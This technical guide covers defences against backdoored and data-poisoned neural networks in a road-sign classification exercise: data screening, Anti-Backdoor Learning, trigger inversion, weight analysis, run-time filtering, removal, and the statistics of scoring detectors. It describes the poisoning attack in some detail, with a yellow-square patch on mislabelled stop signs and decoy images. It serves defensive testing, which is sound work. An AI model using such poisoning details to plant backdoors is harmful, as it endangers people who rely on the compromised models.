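$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

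Here *R*(*x*ᵢ) is the feature list of image *i*, and *R̂* is the average list for all images with the same label. The vector *v* is the direction in which the class's features vary most, found by singular value decomposition. The score is the squared distance between the image and the class average along that direction. For example, if nine clean images have the value 0 along *v* and one patched image has the value 10, the average is 1, so the clean images each score 1 and the patched image scores 81.

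The smaller the poisoned share of a class, the further the poisoned images must be from the clean ones to guarantee that the method works. Tran and colleagues prove that it separates the two groups well if their averages are at least √(6/ε) standard deviations apart, where ε is the poisoned share. The 236 stop signs make up 10.6% of their class, so the guarantee requires a distance of about 7.5 standard deviations. At 1%, it would require 24.5. The method can also work at shorter distances, but without the guarantee.

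The screen was tested on CIFAR-10, which has 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. The triggers were single pixels and small X and L shapes. In 13 of 18 tests with 250 poisoned images, at most one poisoned image remained after screening. In the other five, between 7 and 57 remained. In all five of those tests, the backdoor had worked on fewer than 90% of triggered test images before screening. The screen seems to work best when the first model has learned the backdoor well, so a company that tests it on weak backdoors can expect it to miss more images, even when the data contains just as many poisoned ones.

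The few poisoned images that screening missed did little harm. A network retrained on the screened data gave the planted answer at most 1.5 percentage points more often than a network trained on clean data. When the team applied the same calculation to raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

Spectral Signatures removes a fixed number of the highest-scoring images from every class, equal to 1.5 times the assumed amount of poison, whether or not the class contains any. It does not report whether a class is poisoned. If the company assumes up to 10% of a class could be poisoned, the method will remove 15% of every class, or about 6,000 of the company's 40,000 images. At least 5,600 of those will be clean.

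The test plan requires a yes-or-no answer, so the defenders have to add a rule. They could base it on the ratio of each class's largest singular value to its second-largest. These values measure how much the class's features vary along the two directions in which they vary most. In one CIFAR-10 test, the ratio was 1.07 for clean bird images and 1.34 once the class included patched planes. In another, patched cars raised the ratio for cats from 1.14 to 1.83. Two examples are far too few to set a cut-off, but the company can calculate the ratio for all 43 classes in its clean practice trials.

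The screen will probably miss most of the decoys. Each class has only four, too few to affect *v* much, and they are correctly labelled.

Researchers still study the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code.

### Catching the patch during training

A network learns to recognise a fixed patch faster than it learns to recognise an object such as a stop sign. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn. For six of them, including the BadNets patch, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs, while the loss on clean images fell slowly.

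Their safeguard, ABL, uses this difference in speed. The loss on an image is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the image's label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.92. ABL runs in four steps:

1. For 20 epochs, train with a floor of 0.5 under the loss. If the loss on an image drops below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61, the algorithm pushes it back up.
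2. Rank all the training images by loss and set aside the 1% with the lowest.
3. Train on all the data for 60 epochs to restore accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, raise the loss on the images set aside and lower it on the rest, so that the model unlearns the link between the patch and its label.

The floor keeps the loss on clean images near 0.5, but the loss on patched images drops so quickly that it falls below the floor. Without the floor, only 26% of the images that ABL set aside on CIFAR-10 were poisoned, compared with 89% on German road signs. With the floor, all the images it set aside on both datasets were poisoned.

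Those tests had a 10% poisoning rate, ten times the 1% of images that ABL set aside. In the road-sign trial, ABL would set aside 400 images, but only 236 of the altered images have false labels, so at least 164 of the images it unlearns would have correct labels. This may not matter much, because when Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and set aside 1%, the attack success rate (ASR) of the BadNets patch still fell from 99.5% to 3.0%.

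Clean accuracy in that test rose from 85.6% to 88.1%, but ABL may not have caused the increase. The team used random cropping and similar data augmentation in the middle stage of ABL, but not when training the undefended models. A fair comparison would use the same augmentation in both runs.

The decoys could make ABL less effective. They force the network to use both the square and the sign, so the loss on patched stop signs may fall more slowly. The published tests didn't cover a patch with decoys, so the company should plot the loss on its altered images before relying on ABL.

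ABL doesn't produce an alarm either, since it sets aside 1% of the images even when all the data is clean. The labels of those images can still give a warning. Images labelled "50 km/h" make up 5.6% of the training set, so if ABL picked at random, about 22 of the 400 images it sets aside would have that label. If 200 do, somebody should inspect them. But clean classes with very uniform pictures could also be over-represented, so the defenders need to know which labels ABL tends to set aside on clean data.

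### Searching the finished model for a trigger

The model inspector doesn't see the training data, only the model and some clean images. In Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues use trigger inversion to look for a planted patch. For each class *y*, an algorithm searches for the mask *m* and pattern *t* that minimise

$$\ell\big(y, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

averaged over the clean images. Here *x′* is an image with the trigger applied, as in the patch formula. The first term is the classification loss, which is low when the model *f* assigns the changed images to class *y*. The second is a penalty on the size of the mask, |*m*|, which is the sum of its values. An opaque 3 × 3 square has a mask size of 9. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms, and the algorithm adjusts it during the search so that the change works on more than 99% of the images.

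Making a clean model classify every sign as "50 km/h" takes a large change to the images, but if the model has a global backdoor, which works on every class, a change the size of the patch is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore searches for the smallest such change for each class and looks for a mask much smaller than the others.

Suppose a ten-class model gives these mask sizes:

| Mask size | 9 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 53 | 55 | 57 | 58 | 60 | 62 |
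|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the median, 54 | 45 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Outlier index | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The median size is 54, and the median absolute deviation (the median of the distances in the second row) is 4. Multiplying 4 by 1.4826 gives 5.93, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Each index is the distance divided by 5.93. The smallest mask scores 45 / 5.93 = 7.6, far above the threshold of 2, so the inspector reports a backdoor aimed at that class. It ignores unusually large masks because a class that is hard to reach isn't suspicious.

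The index uses medians because an outlier hardly affects them. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation (50.4 and 14.4 here), the smallest mask would score only 2.9, since the outlier itself inflates the standard deviation and so lowers its own score.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, which all had anomaly scores above 3, while the clean versions all scored below 2. In the four models with BadNets patches, the recovered triggers were in the same place as the real ones. On German road signs, the real patch had a mask size of 16 and the recovered one 14.7. On a face-recognition model with larger images, the sizes were 576 and 171, so a recovered trigger can be much smaller than the planted one and still work. This is because the search looks for the smallest change that produces the error, and the model may have learned only part of the patch.

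According to Wang and colleagues, a mask with an index above the threshold of 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. That probability applies to a single class, but the inspector checks all of them. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, so a clean model with 43 independent classes would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

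The real figure is probably lower, since their clean models all passed, including those with more than 1,000 classes. But in one backdoored model with 1,283 classes, the inspector flagged 23 wrong classes along with the right one. The company should choose its cut-off from the scores of its own clean models instead of copying the value of 2.

The yellow square changes the answer only on stop signs, which make up about 4% of the company's images. The search algorithm will look for a larger change, because the change it finds must work on 99% of images from all classes. The resulting mask for "50 km/h" may not stand out from the other masks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this type of trigger and propose an adaptation.

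One solution is to search each pair of source and target classes separately, because the patch is still a small change when the search covers only stop signs. But a 43-class model has 1,806 such pairs. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class on the model with 1,283 classes. At that speed, searching once per class would take about ten minutes for a 43-class model, and searching every pair would take more than seven hours.

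To find out whether the patch or its condition causes a miss, the referee can add ten models with a global patch and no decoys, and leave them out of the main count. If the inspector detects these but misses the stop-sign models, it works but its assumption doesn't fit the exercise. If it misses both, the defenders should look for a fault in the software or settings.

A full search of the model with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and some larger face-recognition models would have taken up to 17 days. Stopping most of the searches early cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3, and the inspector still found the right class.

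Stopping early can miss the true target class. Reese and colleagues describe K-Arm, a TrojAI method that runs a few steps on one class at a time and spends more time on the promising ones. In one model, the target class had the smallest mask after the first round, but in another its mask was larger than many others until the fifth round, so an inspector that discarded classes after one round could have missed it. K-Arm sometimes returns to classes that look unpromising. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods, one of them Neural Cleanse.

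Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme, especially on the larger models of later rounds. They measure detection by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The trigger-inversion method ODSCAN scored 0.951 in the object-detection round of August 2022 and 0.926 in that of February 2023. Several older scanners would have needed an average of 50 hours per model in the August 2022 round, where the limit was ten minutes.

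The image-classification teams spent much of their effort on false alarms, such as those caused by two easily confused classes. Ex-Ray, an add-on for trigger-inversion tools, checks whether the features changed by the recovered trigger largely overlap with the natural differences between the two classes. If they do, it dismisses the alarm. This improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

TopoTrigger, another TrojAI method, looks for triggers made of few separate pieces and generates several candidates. Both choices suit a plain square. Reese and colleagues warn that such methods, which adjust an input image step by step, can reconstruct complicated triggers badly or incompletely.

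### Looking for the patch in the weights

A model inspector can also examine the weights without running the model on any image. The simplest version feeds a few statistics for each layer to a classifier trained on clean and backdoored models, and raises an alarm if the suspicion score is above the cut-off. Once trained, the classifier checks a model very quickly.

The method assumes that planting a patch changes the weights similarly across models, and by more than ordinary training does. A TrojAI team tested this by applying logistic regression, a simple classification method, to selected weights, and the results depended heavily on the round.

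| Round | Weight classifier, best ROC-AUC | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

In the third of these rounds, the weight classifier was barely better than guessing. Reese and colleagues note that this round had more varied datasets and architectures, which could explain the drop. Another team's weight statistics still reached 0.75.

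Most of these models had started from the same pre-trained networks, but the road-sign company trains from random weights. This is a problem because the neurons in a layer, its small computing units, have no natural order. If two neurons swap places along with all their connections, the network gives the same answers but its list of weights is different. The weight in position 500 may therefore do different jobs in different models.

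The same team addressed this by sorting the weights in each layer by size. Sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 on German road sign classifiers from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which were trained from random starting weights. But sorting also discards each weight's position, which is useful information when models share a starting point. For one type of network in the September 2022 round, it lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.80. Whether to sort therefore depends on how the company trains its models.

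In a smaller experiment with pictures of clothing, the sorted version needed only 20 practice models to score above 0.95, and the road-sign plan provides 20 practice trials. This is encouraging, but the clothing networks had only three or five layers, and Reese and colleagues report that detection from weights gets harder as models grow.

A simpler check needs no practice models. The last layer of a classifier usually has one row of weights for each class. If a patch can turn any image into "50 km/h", that class must respond to a much wider range of features than the others, so its row tends to have large positive weights. The inspector adds up each row and applies a standard outlier test to the totals. Like Neural Cleanse, this check is designed for triggers that work on images from every class, so the stop-sign patch may leave a weaker trace.

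Weight analysis produces a suspicion score, such as 0.93, but no trigger for an analyst to test. Neural Cleanse can recover a candidate trigger, such as a yellow square, which the analyst can stamp on a few stop signs to see how the model responds. One of the TrojAI teams suggests using weight analysis as a fast first check and trigger inversion to confirm its alarms.

### Filtering live images

The run-time filter has to judge one picture at a time. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming picture with several randomly chosen clean ones and checks how the model's output changes. Blending an ordinary stop sign with a yield sign lowers the model's confidence, but if the picture contains a patch that overrides everything else, the model still gives the planted answer with high confidence.

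The filter measures this uncertainty with entropy. For each blended copy, the model gives a probability *y*ᵢ to every class, and the filter averages the entropies of *N* copies:

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(-\sum_i y_i \log_2 y_i\right)$$

A copy's entropy is 0 if the model assigns it to one class with certainty, 1 if the model splits the probability evenly between two classes, and 5.4 if it splits it evenly across all 43. The defence raises an alarm when the average entropy across the copies is low.

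*H* measures the model's uncertainty about each blended copy, although Gao and colleagues describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes. If the model classified one copy as "stop", the next as "yield" and the third as "80 km/h", each with complete certainty, *H* would be 0 and the filter would reject a clean image. This may be rare, because blended images usually confuse a model, but a very confident model could produce more false alarms than readers would expect from that description.

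The defenders can set the alarm level without seeing any triggered images. On German road signs, clean images had an average entropy of 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.19. If these scores follow a normal distribution, 1% of them lie below 0.53 − 2.33 × 0.19 = 0.09, close to the 0.081 that Gao and colleagues used. The company has enough clean images that it doesn't need to assume a normal distribution. It can run the filter on 10,000 of them and set the alarm level at the score that only 100 fall below.

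At that setting, the filter missed none of 2,000 triggered road signs. It missed 1.85% of handwritten digits triggered with a nine-pixel square, while rejecting 1% of clean ones. Gao and colleagues say that misses always stayed below 1% at this setting, but their result for the square contradicts this. Both miss rates would still easily satisfy the company's plan, under which the filter must reject at least 90% of triggered images and at most 1% of clean ones.

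Ten blended copies were enough for the road signs. They added about 6.1 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond classification, more than doubling the total time. The copies can run in parallel if the camera system needs a faster result.

However, these triggers worked on every class, whereas the company's backdoor needs both the square and a stop sign. Blending a patched stop sign with a yield sign leaves the square visible but makes the stop sign harder to recognise. Gao and colleagues tried a trigger that worked on seven of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The scores of clean and triggered images had visibly different distributions, but Gao and colleagues conclude that a defender with no triggered samples probably couldn't use the difference, and they put such triggers outside the scope of their method. The ten extra models with a global patch are therefore useful for testing the filter as well.

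### Removing the backdoor

After an alarm, the safest response is usually to discard the model and train a new one on trusted data. A company that bought one may not be able to do this, so it might try to repair the model.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, use the observation that some neurons in a backdoored network respond to the trigger but are almost inactive on clean images. They run clean images through the network and measure how active each neuron is in the last convolutional layer, one of the layers that detect visual patterns. They delete the least active neurons first and stop when accuracy on clean images has dropped by a set amount, such as four percentage points. They then briefly fine-tune the network on clean images.

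Fine-tuning alone often fails because clean images don't activate the backdoor neurons, so training on those images leaves the neurons largely unchanged. On US traffic signs with a Post-it note as the trigger, fine-tuning alone reduced the ASR from 99% to 92%, and fine-pruning reduced it to 29%. Any wrong answer counted as a success for this backdoor, so some of the remaining 29% may be ordinary mistakes. Liu and colleagues also built an attack that evades pruning alone, but fine-pruning reduced its ASR on traffic signs from 90% to 37%.

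Later tests were much less favourable. Li, Koren and colleagues compared fine-pruning with ABL on German road signs, putting a BadNets patch on 10% of the training images.

| | ASR | Clean accuracy after poisoning | Clean accuracy without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 99.6% | 88.6% | 90.1% |
| ABL | 0.03% | 96.0% | 96.4% |

Fine-pruning barely weakened the backdoor and reduced the model's accuracy by nearly nine points. The comparison comes from ABL's developers, who had an interest in the outcome, and ABL benefits from access to the training data. But Wang and colleagues also found that fine-pruning quickly reduced accuracy on their own German road-sign model. The company's task is similar enough that it shouldn't rely on fine-pruning without testing it.

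A company shouldn't repair every model as a precaution, because fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of a model that had no backdoor by almost eight points (last column of the table).

A repair can also use the trigger the inspector found. Li, Koren and colleagues took triggers recovered by Neural Cleanse, stamped them on 500 clean CIFAR-10 images and made the model unlearn the link between the triggers and the target class. The ASR fell from 100% to 0.12%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. This only works if the inspector has recovered something close to the real trigger.

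Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. The referee should therefore keep the original model for comparison and measure both the ASR and the clean accuracy before and after a repair. TrojAI combined these two measures into a score called fidelity.

### Logging each stage separately

If the company records only whether the pipeline stopped the backdoor, it won't know which stage stopped it. Each stage needs its own log of raw scores and alarms, so that the referee can later check whether a miss was close to the cut-off.

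| Stage | What the software stores | What the referee adds from the key |
|---|---|---|
| Data screen | Outlier score of every image; two largest singular values of every class | Number of mislabelled stop signs and decoys among the flagged images |
| Training safeguard | Loss on every image after 20 epochs; list of images set aside | Number of altered images on the list; ASR with and without the safeguard |
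| Trigger inversion | Mask, pattern, mask size and index for every class | Whether the flagged class and the position of the mask are right |
| Weight analysis | Suspicion score | Whether the model is backdoored |
| Run-time filter | Entropy of every image and the model's answer | Whether the image carries the patch |
| Removal | Model before and after the repair | ASR and clean accuracy of both |

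Every entry also needs the trial number, the file's hash, the version of the tool, the cut-off and the running time. Crashes and time-outs should have their own code. If a time-out is recorded as "no alarm", a model that the scanner didn't finish checking looks the same as a clean one.

The referee should record whether the backdoor caused each alarm. If the inspector flags the trial's model because of a small mask for "yield", it has caught a backdoored model, but the mask has nothing to do with the yellow square. The model's clean twin might have the same flaw and also be flagged. The log for the run-time filter should separate patched stop signs that the model classifies as "50 km/h" from those it still classifies as "stop", because only the first group is dangerous if the filter lets it through.

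The plan's two runs might produce logs like these for one of the extra trials with a global patch, in which all 400 altered images have the label "50 km/h". The numbers are invented.

| Stage | Tested alone | All stages acting |
|---|---|---|
| Data screen | Flags 390 of 400 altered images | Removes the same 390 |
| Training safeguard | ASR falls from 97% to 4% | ASR is 1% |
| Trigger inversion | Index of 4.1, alarm | Index of 1.2, no alarm |
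| Run-time filter | Rejects 188 of 200 patched signs | Rejects 3 of 200 patched signs |

In the last column, the data screen left the model without a working backdoor. The inspector therefore correctly reports nothing, and the filter does no harm by passing patched signs, because the model classifies them correctly. The middle column shows what these two later checks can do when a backdoor reaches them.

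The late stages need this separate test because a backdoor can bypass the earlier ones. If the company downloads a finished model next year, the inspector will be the first check run on it. An employee could also swap the model file after training.

Testing only the cases that get past the data screen would also leave too few to judge by. Suppose the screen stops 45 of 50 backdoored trials and the inspector catches four of the remaining five. Its detection rate is 80%, but with five cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%. Those five cases aren't typical, either. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the data screen left the most poison behind when the backdoor was weak, and a weak backdoor may also be harder for the inspector to find. Testers should therefore run the inspector on all 50 undefended models and report its results for the five that got past the screen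 in a separate column.

Testing ABL takes more training runs because ABL changes the training process, so it can't just record alarms during a normal run. Each trial needs four models: an ordinary one, one trained on the screened data, one trained with ABL on all the data, and one trained with ABL on the screened data. The 100 held-out trials therefore need 400 training runs. If the company can't do all 400, it can train the ordinary model for every trial, since the inspector and the filter both need it, and train the other three for a random sample of trials.

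## Scoring the result and counting false alarms

Suppose the referee opens the key after the held-out run of the road-sign exercise and finds that 50 of the 100 trials have a working backdoor and 50 are clean. The data screen or the model inspector raised an alarm in 45 of the backdoored trials and 5 of the clean ones. The detection rate, the share of backdoored trials with an alarm, is 45 / 50 = 90%. The false-alarm rate, the share of clean trials with an alarm, is 5 / 50 = 10%. Both rates just meet the plan's limits.

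The referee should report these two rates instead of overall accuracy, which depends on the share of models that have backdoors. If only one model in a hundred has a backdoor, an inspector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

A data screen also needs a score for individual images. Armory reports true and false positives, the share of each class that the screen removed, and the F1 score, which is 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*). *TP* is the number of poisoned images the screen flagged, *FP* the clean images it flagged and *FN* the poisoned images it missed. A screen that flags 390 of the 400 poisoned images and 1,980 clean ones scores 780 / 2,770 = 0.28, because about five in six of the images it flags are clean.

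It also matters which clean images the screen removes. If all 1,980 were genuine "50 km/h" signs, only 20 of the 2,000 would be left to train on. Armory's perplexity score compares the classes of the false alarms with those of all the clean data. Its documentation describes a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical distributions, but the printed formula can't give less than 1, so a minus sign is probably missing. A second measure compares removal rates within each class. If a screen removes 2% of typical stop signs and 30% of unusual ones, such as signs covered in snow, the 28-point difference is a warning that the retrained model may do badly in winter.

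### Ranking the models without a cut-off

ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones, whatever the cut-off. The inspector in the earlier example gave three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored model has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean model, so the ROC-AUC is 8 / 9, or about 0.89.

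The ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six scores leaves it at 0.89, but the highest score drops to 0.45, so a cut-off of 0.7 catches nothing. The company therefore also needs the detection and false-alarm rates at its own cut-off. If those rates are bad and the ROC-AUC is good, the defenders probably chose the wrong cut-off, which is easier to fix than a bad detector.

TrojAI began with a different main score, cross-entropy. Each detector gave the probability that a model was backdoored, and the evaluators averaged −ln *p* over all the models, where *p* is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a paper from one of the competing teams, gives the target for beating a round as 0.3465.

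The table shows three detectors that are right about the same 90 models out of 100 and differ only in how confident they are.

| Probability the detector gives to its own answer | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.47 |
| 99.9% | 0.69 |

The cautious detector beats the target, while the most confident one does no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues explain that early detectors were reasonably accurate but badly calibrated: their stated probabilities didn't match how often they were right. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities and soon learned to cap them so that no single mistake could dominate their average score. The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main score to reward detectors for telling backdoored models from clean ones.

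### How little a small test proves

Suppose a detector catches ten backdoored models out of ten. If its true detection rate is *p*, and the models are independent, the chance of this result is *p*¹⁰. A detector that misses about a quarter of all backdoors (*p* = 0.74) would still get a perfect score about 5% of the time. Ten out of ten therefore shows only that the detection rate is at least 74%, at 95% confidence.

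| Detection rate to be shown at 95% confidence | Backdoored models needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 74% | 10 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

Misses make the bound worse. The company caught 45 out of 50, which supports a true detection rate of only about 80% or more, and its 5 false alarms in 50 are compatible with a true rate as high as about 20%. The defenders would have to catch at least 49 of the 50 to show at 95% confidence that the detection rate is above 90%. The plan applies its pass mark to the rates observed in the run. This is a reasonable way to settle a contest, but the referee should print the bounds next to those rates.

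Counting images or repeated runs instead of backdoored models overstates the size of a test. If the referee tries the run-time filter on 400 patched signs for each of 50 models, the test produces 20,000 results but covers only 50 backdoors. A filter that fails completely on five models and works perfectly on the rest catches 90% of the images, and a bound calculated from 20,000 images would be misleadingly tight. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) ran each detector five times on each of 10 backdoored models, because the detectors start from random values, and calculated its rates over 50 trials. The repeats show how consistent a detector is on one model, but the trials still cover only 10 models.

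All these bounds assume that future models resemble the tested ones. NIST's *Results*, the guide to the TrojAI leaderboard, warns that the scores apply only to the dataset tested and don't measure a detector's general quality. The warning is justified. When the evaluators ran detectors from the third image round on models from the second and fourth, one team's detectors did poorly on both, although they had done well in their own round and all three rounds used artificial traffic signs.

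A change in the training settings or the poisoning rate can alter a detector's results. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector for small language models that had raised no false alarms on clean models trained in the usual way. But two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the alarm threshold. Rescaling the weights removed both false alarms and left none in six clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. In the class-subspace tests, a detector called UNICORN caught 54% of BadNets models at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, whereas its developers had reported 95% at a rate of 5%.

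### When backdoors are rare

Suppose an inspector catches 90% of backdoored models, raises false alarms on 5% of clean ones, and one model in a hundred has a backdoor. Of 10,000 models, 100 are backdoored and the inspector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} = 0.154$$

or about 15%. In TrojAI, where roughly half the models were backdoored, about 95% of the same inspector's alarms would have been true. The inspector is no worse in the first case. There are simply far more clean models for it to be wrong about.

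The company doesn't know how common backdoors are among its models, so the 1% is only an assumption. If one model in a thousand were backdoored, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be true. With the assumed 1%, an alarm is still useful because it raises the probability of a backdoor to 15%, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation against the contractor. A model without an alarm then has about a 0.1% chance of being backdoored.

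A second check can help a great deal. With the same error rates, a check of only the 585 flagged models would confirm 81 of the backdoored ones and about 25 of the clean ones, so 77% of the confirmed alarms would be true. This assumes that the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first.

### Two checks that miss the same models

If two checks each catch 80% of backdoored models, the share that at least one of them catches can be anything from 80% to 100%.

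| Out of 100 backdoored models | Both catch | Only one catches | Neither catches | Caught in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks miss the same models | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| Their misses are independent | 64 | 32 | 4 | 96% |
| They never miss the same model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% |

People often quote the 96% without testing whether the misses are independent. Reese and colleagues compared the scores of different TrojAI detectors and found that the average correlation between two detectors was between 0.71 and 0.87 in the first four image rounds, where 1 is perfect agreement. These correlations exaggerate the problem a little, because two good detectors will agree on most models simply by being right, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong about the same model.

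Combining detectors from different teams improved results in the third image round. The evaluators fed the scores of 17 detectors from three teams into a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its cross-entropy on the holdout models was 0.148, compared with 0.233 for the best forest built from a single team's detectors. Five well-chosen detectors did almost as well, at 0.149. But in the second round, a weighted combination of 12 detectors scored 0.716 on the holdout models, slightly worse than guessing, while the best single detector scored 0.383. The evaluators attribute this to overfitting, possibly made worse by detectors that shared the same mistakes.

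All of those detectors examined finished models. The company's data screen and model inspector examine different things, so their misses may overlap less, but both could miss a backdoor that the model has learned only weakly. The referee can use the logs to count the models that both checks missed. If each check misses 10 of the 50 backdoored models and the misses are independent, both should miss about two. If both miss eight, the two checks together catch 84%, barely more than the 80% that each catches alone.

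### Natural trojans

Two inspectors can also raise the same false alarm, particularly when a clean model contains a natural trojan, a learned shortcut that behaves like a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that sorts aerial photographs and has learned that a football pitch means a school. Somebody could then disguise a military base by building a pitch on it. They prefer the term "natural vulnerability" because nobody planted anything.

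Liu and colleagues downloaded an ordinary image classifier and found that a patch of 25 × 25 pixels in the corner of a photograph made it label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another small bird. When enlarged, the patch looked something like a junco's eyes and beak. A clean model from TrojAI's second round had two classes of artificial sign, both blue octagons, that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A trigger-inversion scanner called ABS recovered a patch resembling that symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse wrongly reported the model as backdoored.

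According to Liu and colleagues, up to 40% of the 552 clean models in that round had natural trojans that were hard to tell from planted ones. Searching only for very small triggers would have avoided many false alarms, but the planted polygons covered from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When ABS searched for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the clean models.

The TrojAI test team used a stricter definition, counting only clean models that at least half the teams' best detectors got wrong. It found far fewer: 2 of the 72 clean test models in the second round, and 1 of 108 in the image round of September 2022. The most affected image round was the first, with 7 of 50. The figures are compatible because one scanner with a loose size limit will raise many alarms that most other detectors don't. In the fourth round, the often-misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial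 training than other clean models. No other setting stood out, and many models with equally strong adversarial training were not often misjudged.

The team then tested directly whether clean models had weaknesses that resembled planted triggers. For each of the September 2022 models, both clean and backdoored, it used software to search for a patch that would make the model misread signs in a consistent way. The patches came in three sizes and were placed either on the sign or in the top right corner of the background. Small patches covering 5% to 15% of the sign were the closest match to the planted polygons. The team ran each search five times from different random starting points.

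Large patches worked on nearly every model, probably because the network treated a large patch as the main sign in the picture. Small patches in the background usually had an attack success rate (ASR) below 20%. Small patches on the sign had higher ASRs, but only backdoored models had a group of these patches with a very high ASR.

Many of those patches turned out to be the planted triggers. Of the patches with an ASR above 80% that were used on a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong answer as that trigger, and most also looked like it. Once the team removed patches that shared a class with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models gave similar results. No small patch on the sign then passed 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

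The team also replaced the optimised patches with plain black ones, random noise and pictures of unfamiliar signs. Small patches of noise or unfamiliar signs almost never reached an ASR of 10% when placed on the sign, although black ones occasionally exceeded that. So these weaknesses mostly depend on a particular pattern, not just on covering part of the sign.

Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack and that natural trojans did not appear to distort the programme's scores. Elsewhere in the report, they say that natural vulnerabilities often led to false alarms. Both statements may be true, but of different rounds, since Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from 2020 and the patch experiment used models made two years later. The patch experiment also ran only five searches per model, so it cannot rule out a stronger patch.

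A low ASR is a hint that nobody planted the trigger, but 80% isn't a safe dividing line between planted triggers and shortcuts. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) recovered triggers from clean models with an ASR of 74% on German road signs, 81% on handwritten digits and 90% on faces. A planted backdoor can also have a low ASR.

*EX-RAY*, the add-on that dismisses alarms caused by natural features, works as follows when it judges a trigger that turns stop signs into "50 km/h" signs:

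1. Find the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes. Copying these neurons' responses from "50 km/h" images into stop-sign images must make the model answer "50 km/h", and copying them the other way must make it answer "stop".
2. Find the corresponding set for ordinary stop signs and stop signs with the recovered trigger.
3. Compare the two sets. If they overlap heavily, the trigger consists of ordinary "50 km/h" features and is probably natural. If they don't, it is probably planted.

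Adding this step to ABS removed between 78% and 100% of its false alarms, depending on the dataset. It also caused up to 30% more missed backdoors, because it misclassified some planted triggers as natural. That may be a good trade where backdoors are rare. In the example with 585 alarms, removing 78% of the 495 false ones would leave 109. If the inspector also lost 30% of its 90 true detections, it would keep 63, and 37% of its alarms would be true instead of 15%.

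The road-sign exercise allows a simpler test because every backdoored model has a clean twin. The referee can stamp the recovered trigger on stop signs and run both models on them. If both misclassify the signs about equally often, the weakness comes from the task or the training data, whereas if only the backdoored model does, the planted patch is the likely cause. Outside an exercise there is no twin, but the company could train a few models on trusted data and use those for comparison.

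Shortcuts like the football pitch don't need a patch at all, so the TrojAI team also tried a statistical approach. It holds the true class fixed and checks whether some irrelevant property of the picture changes the error rate:

$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

Here *p* and *p′* are the error rates with and without the property, *n* and *n′* are the numbers of images, and *p*\* is the error rate across both groups. If a model misreads 12 of 100 stop signs photographed in rain and 15 of 300 in dry weather, *S* is 0.07 / 0.029 = 2.4. A value this large would be unlikely if rain made no difference.

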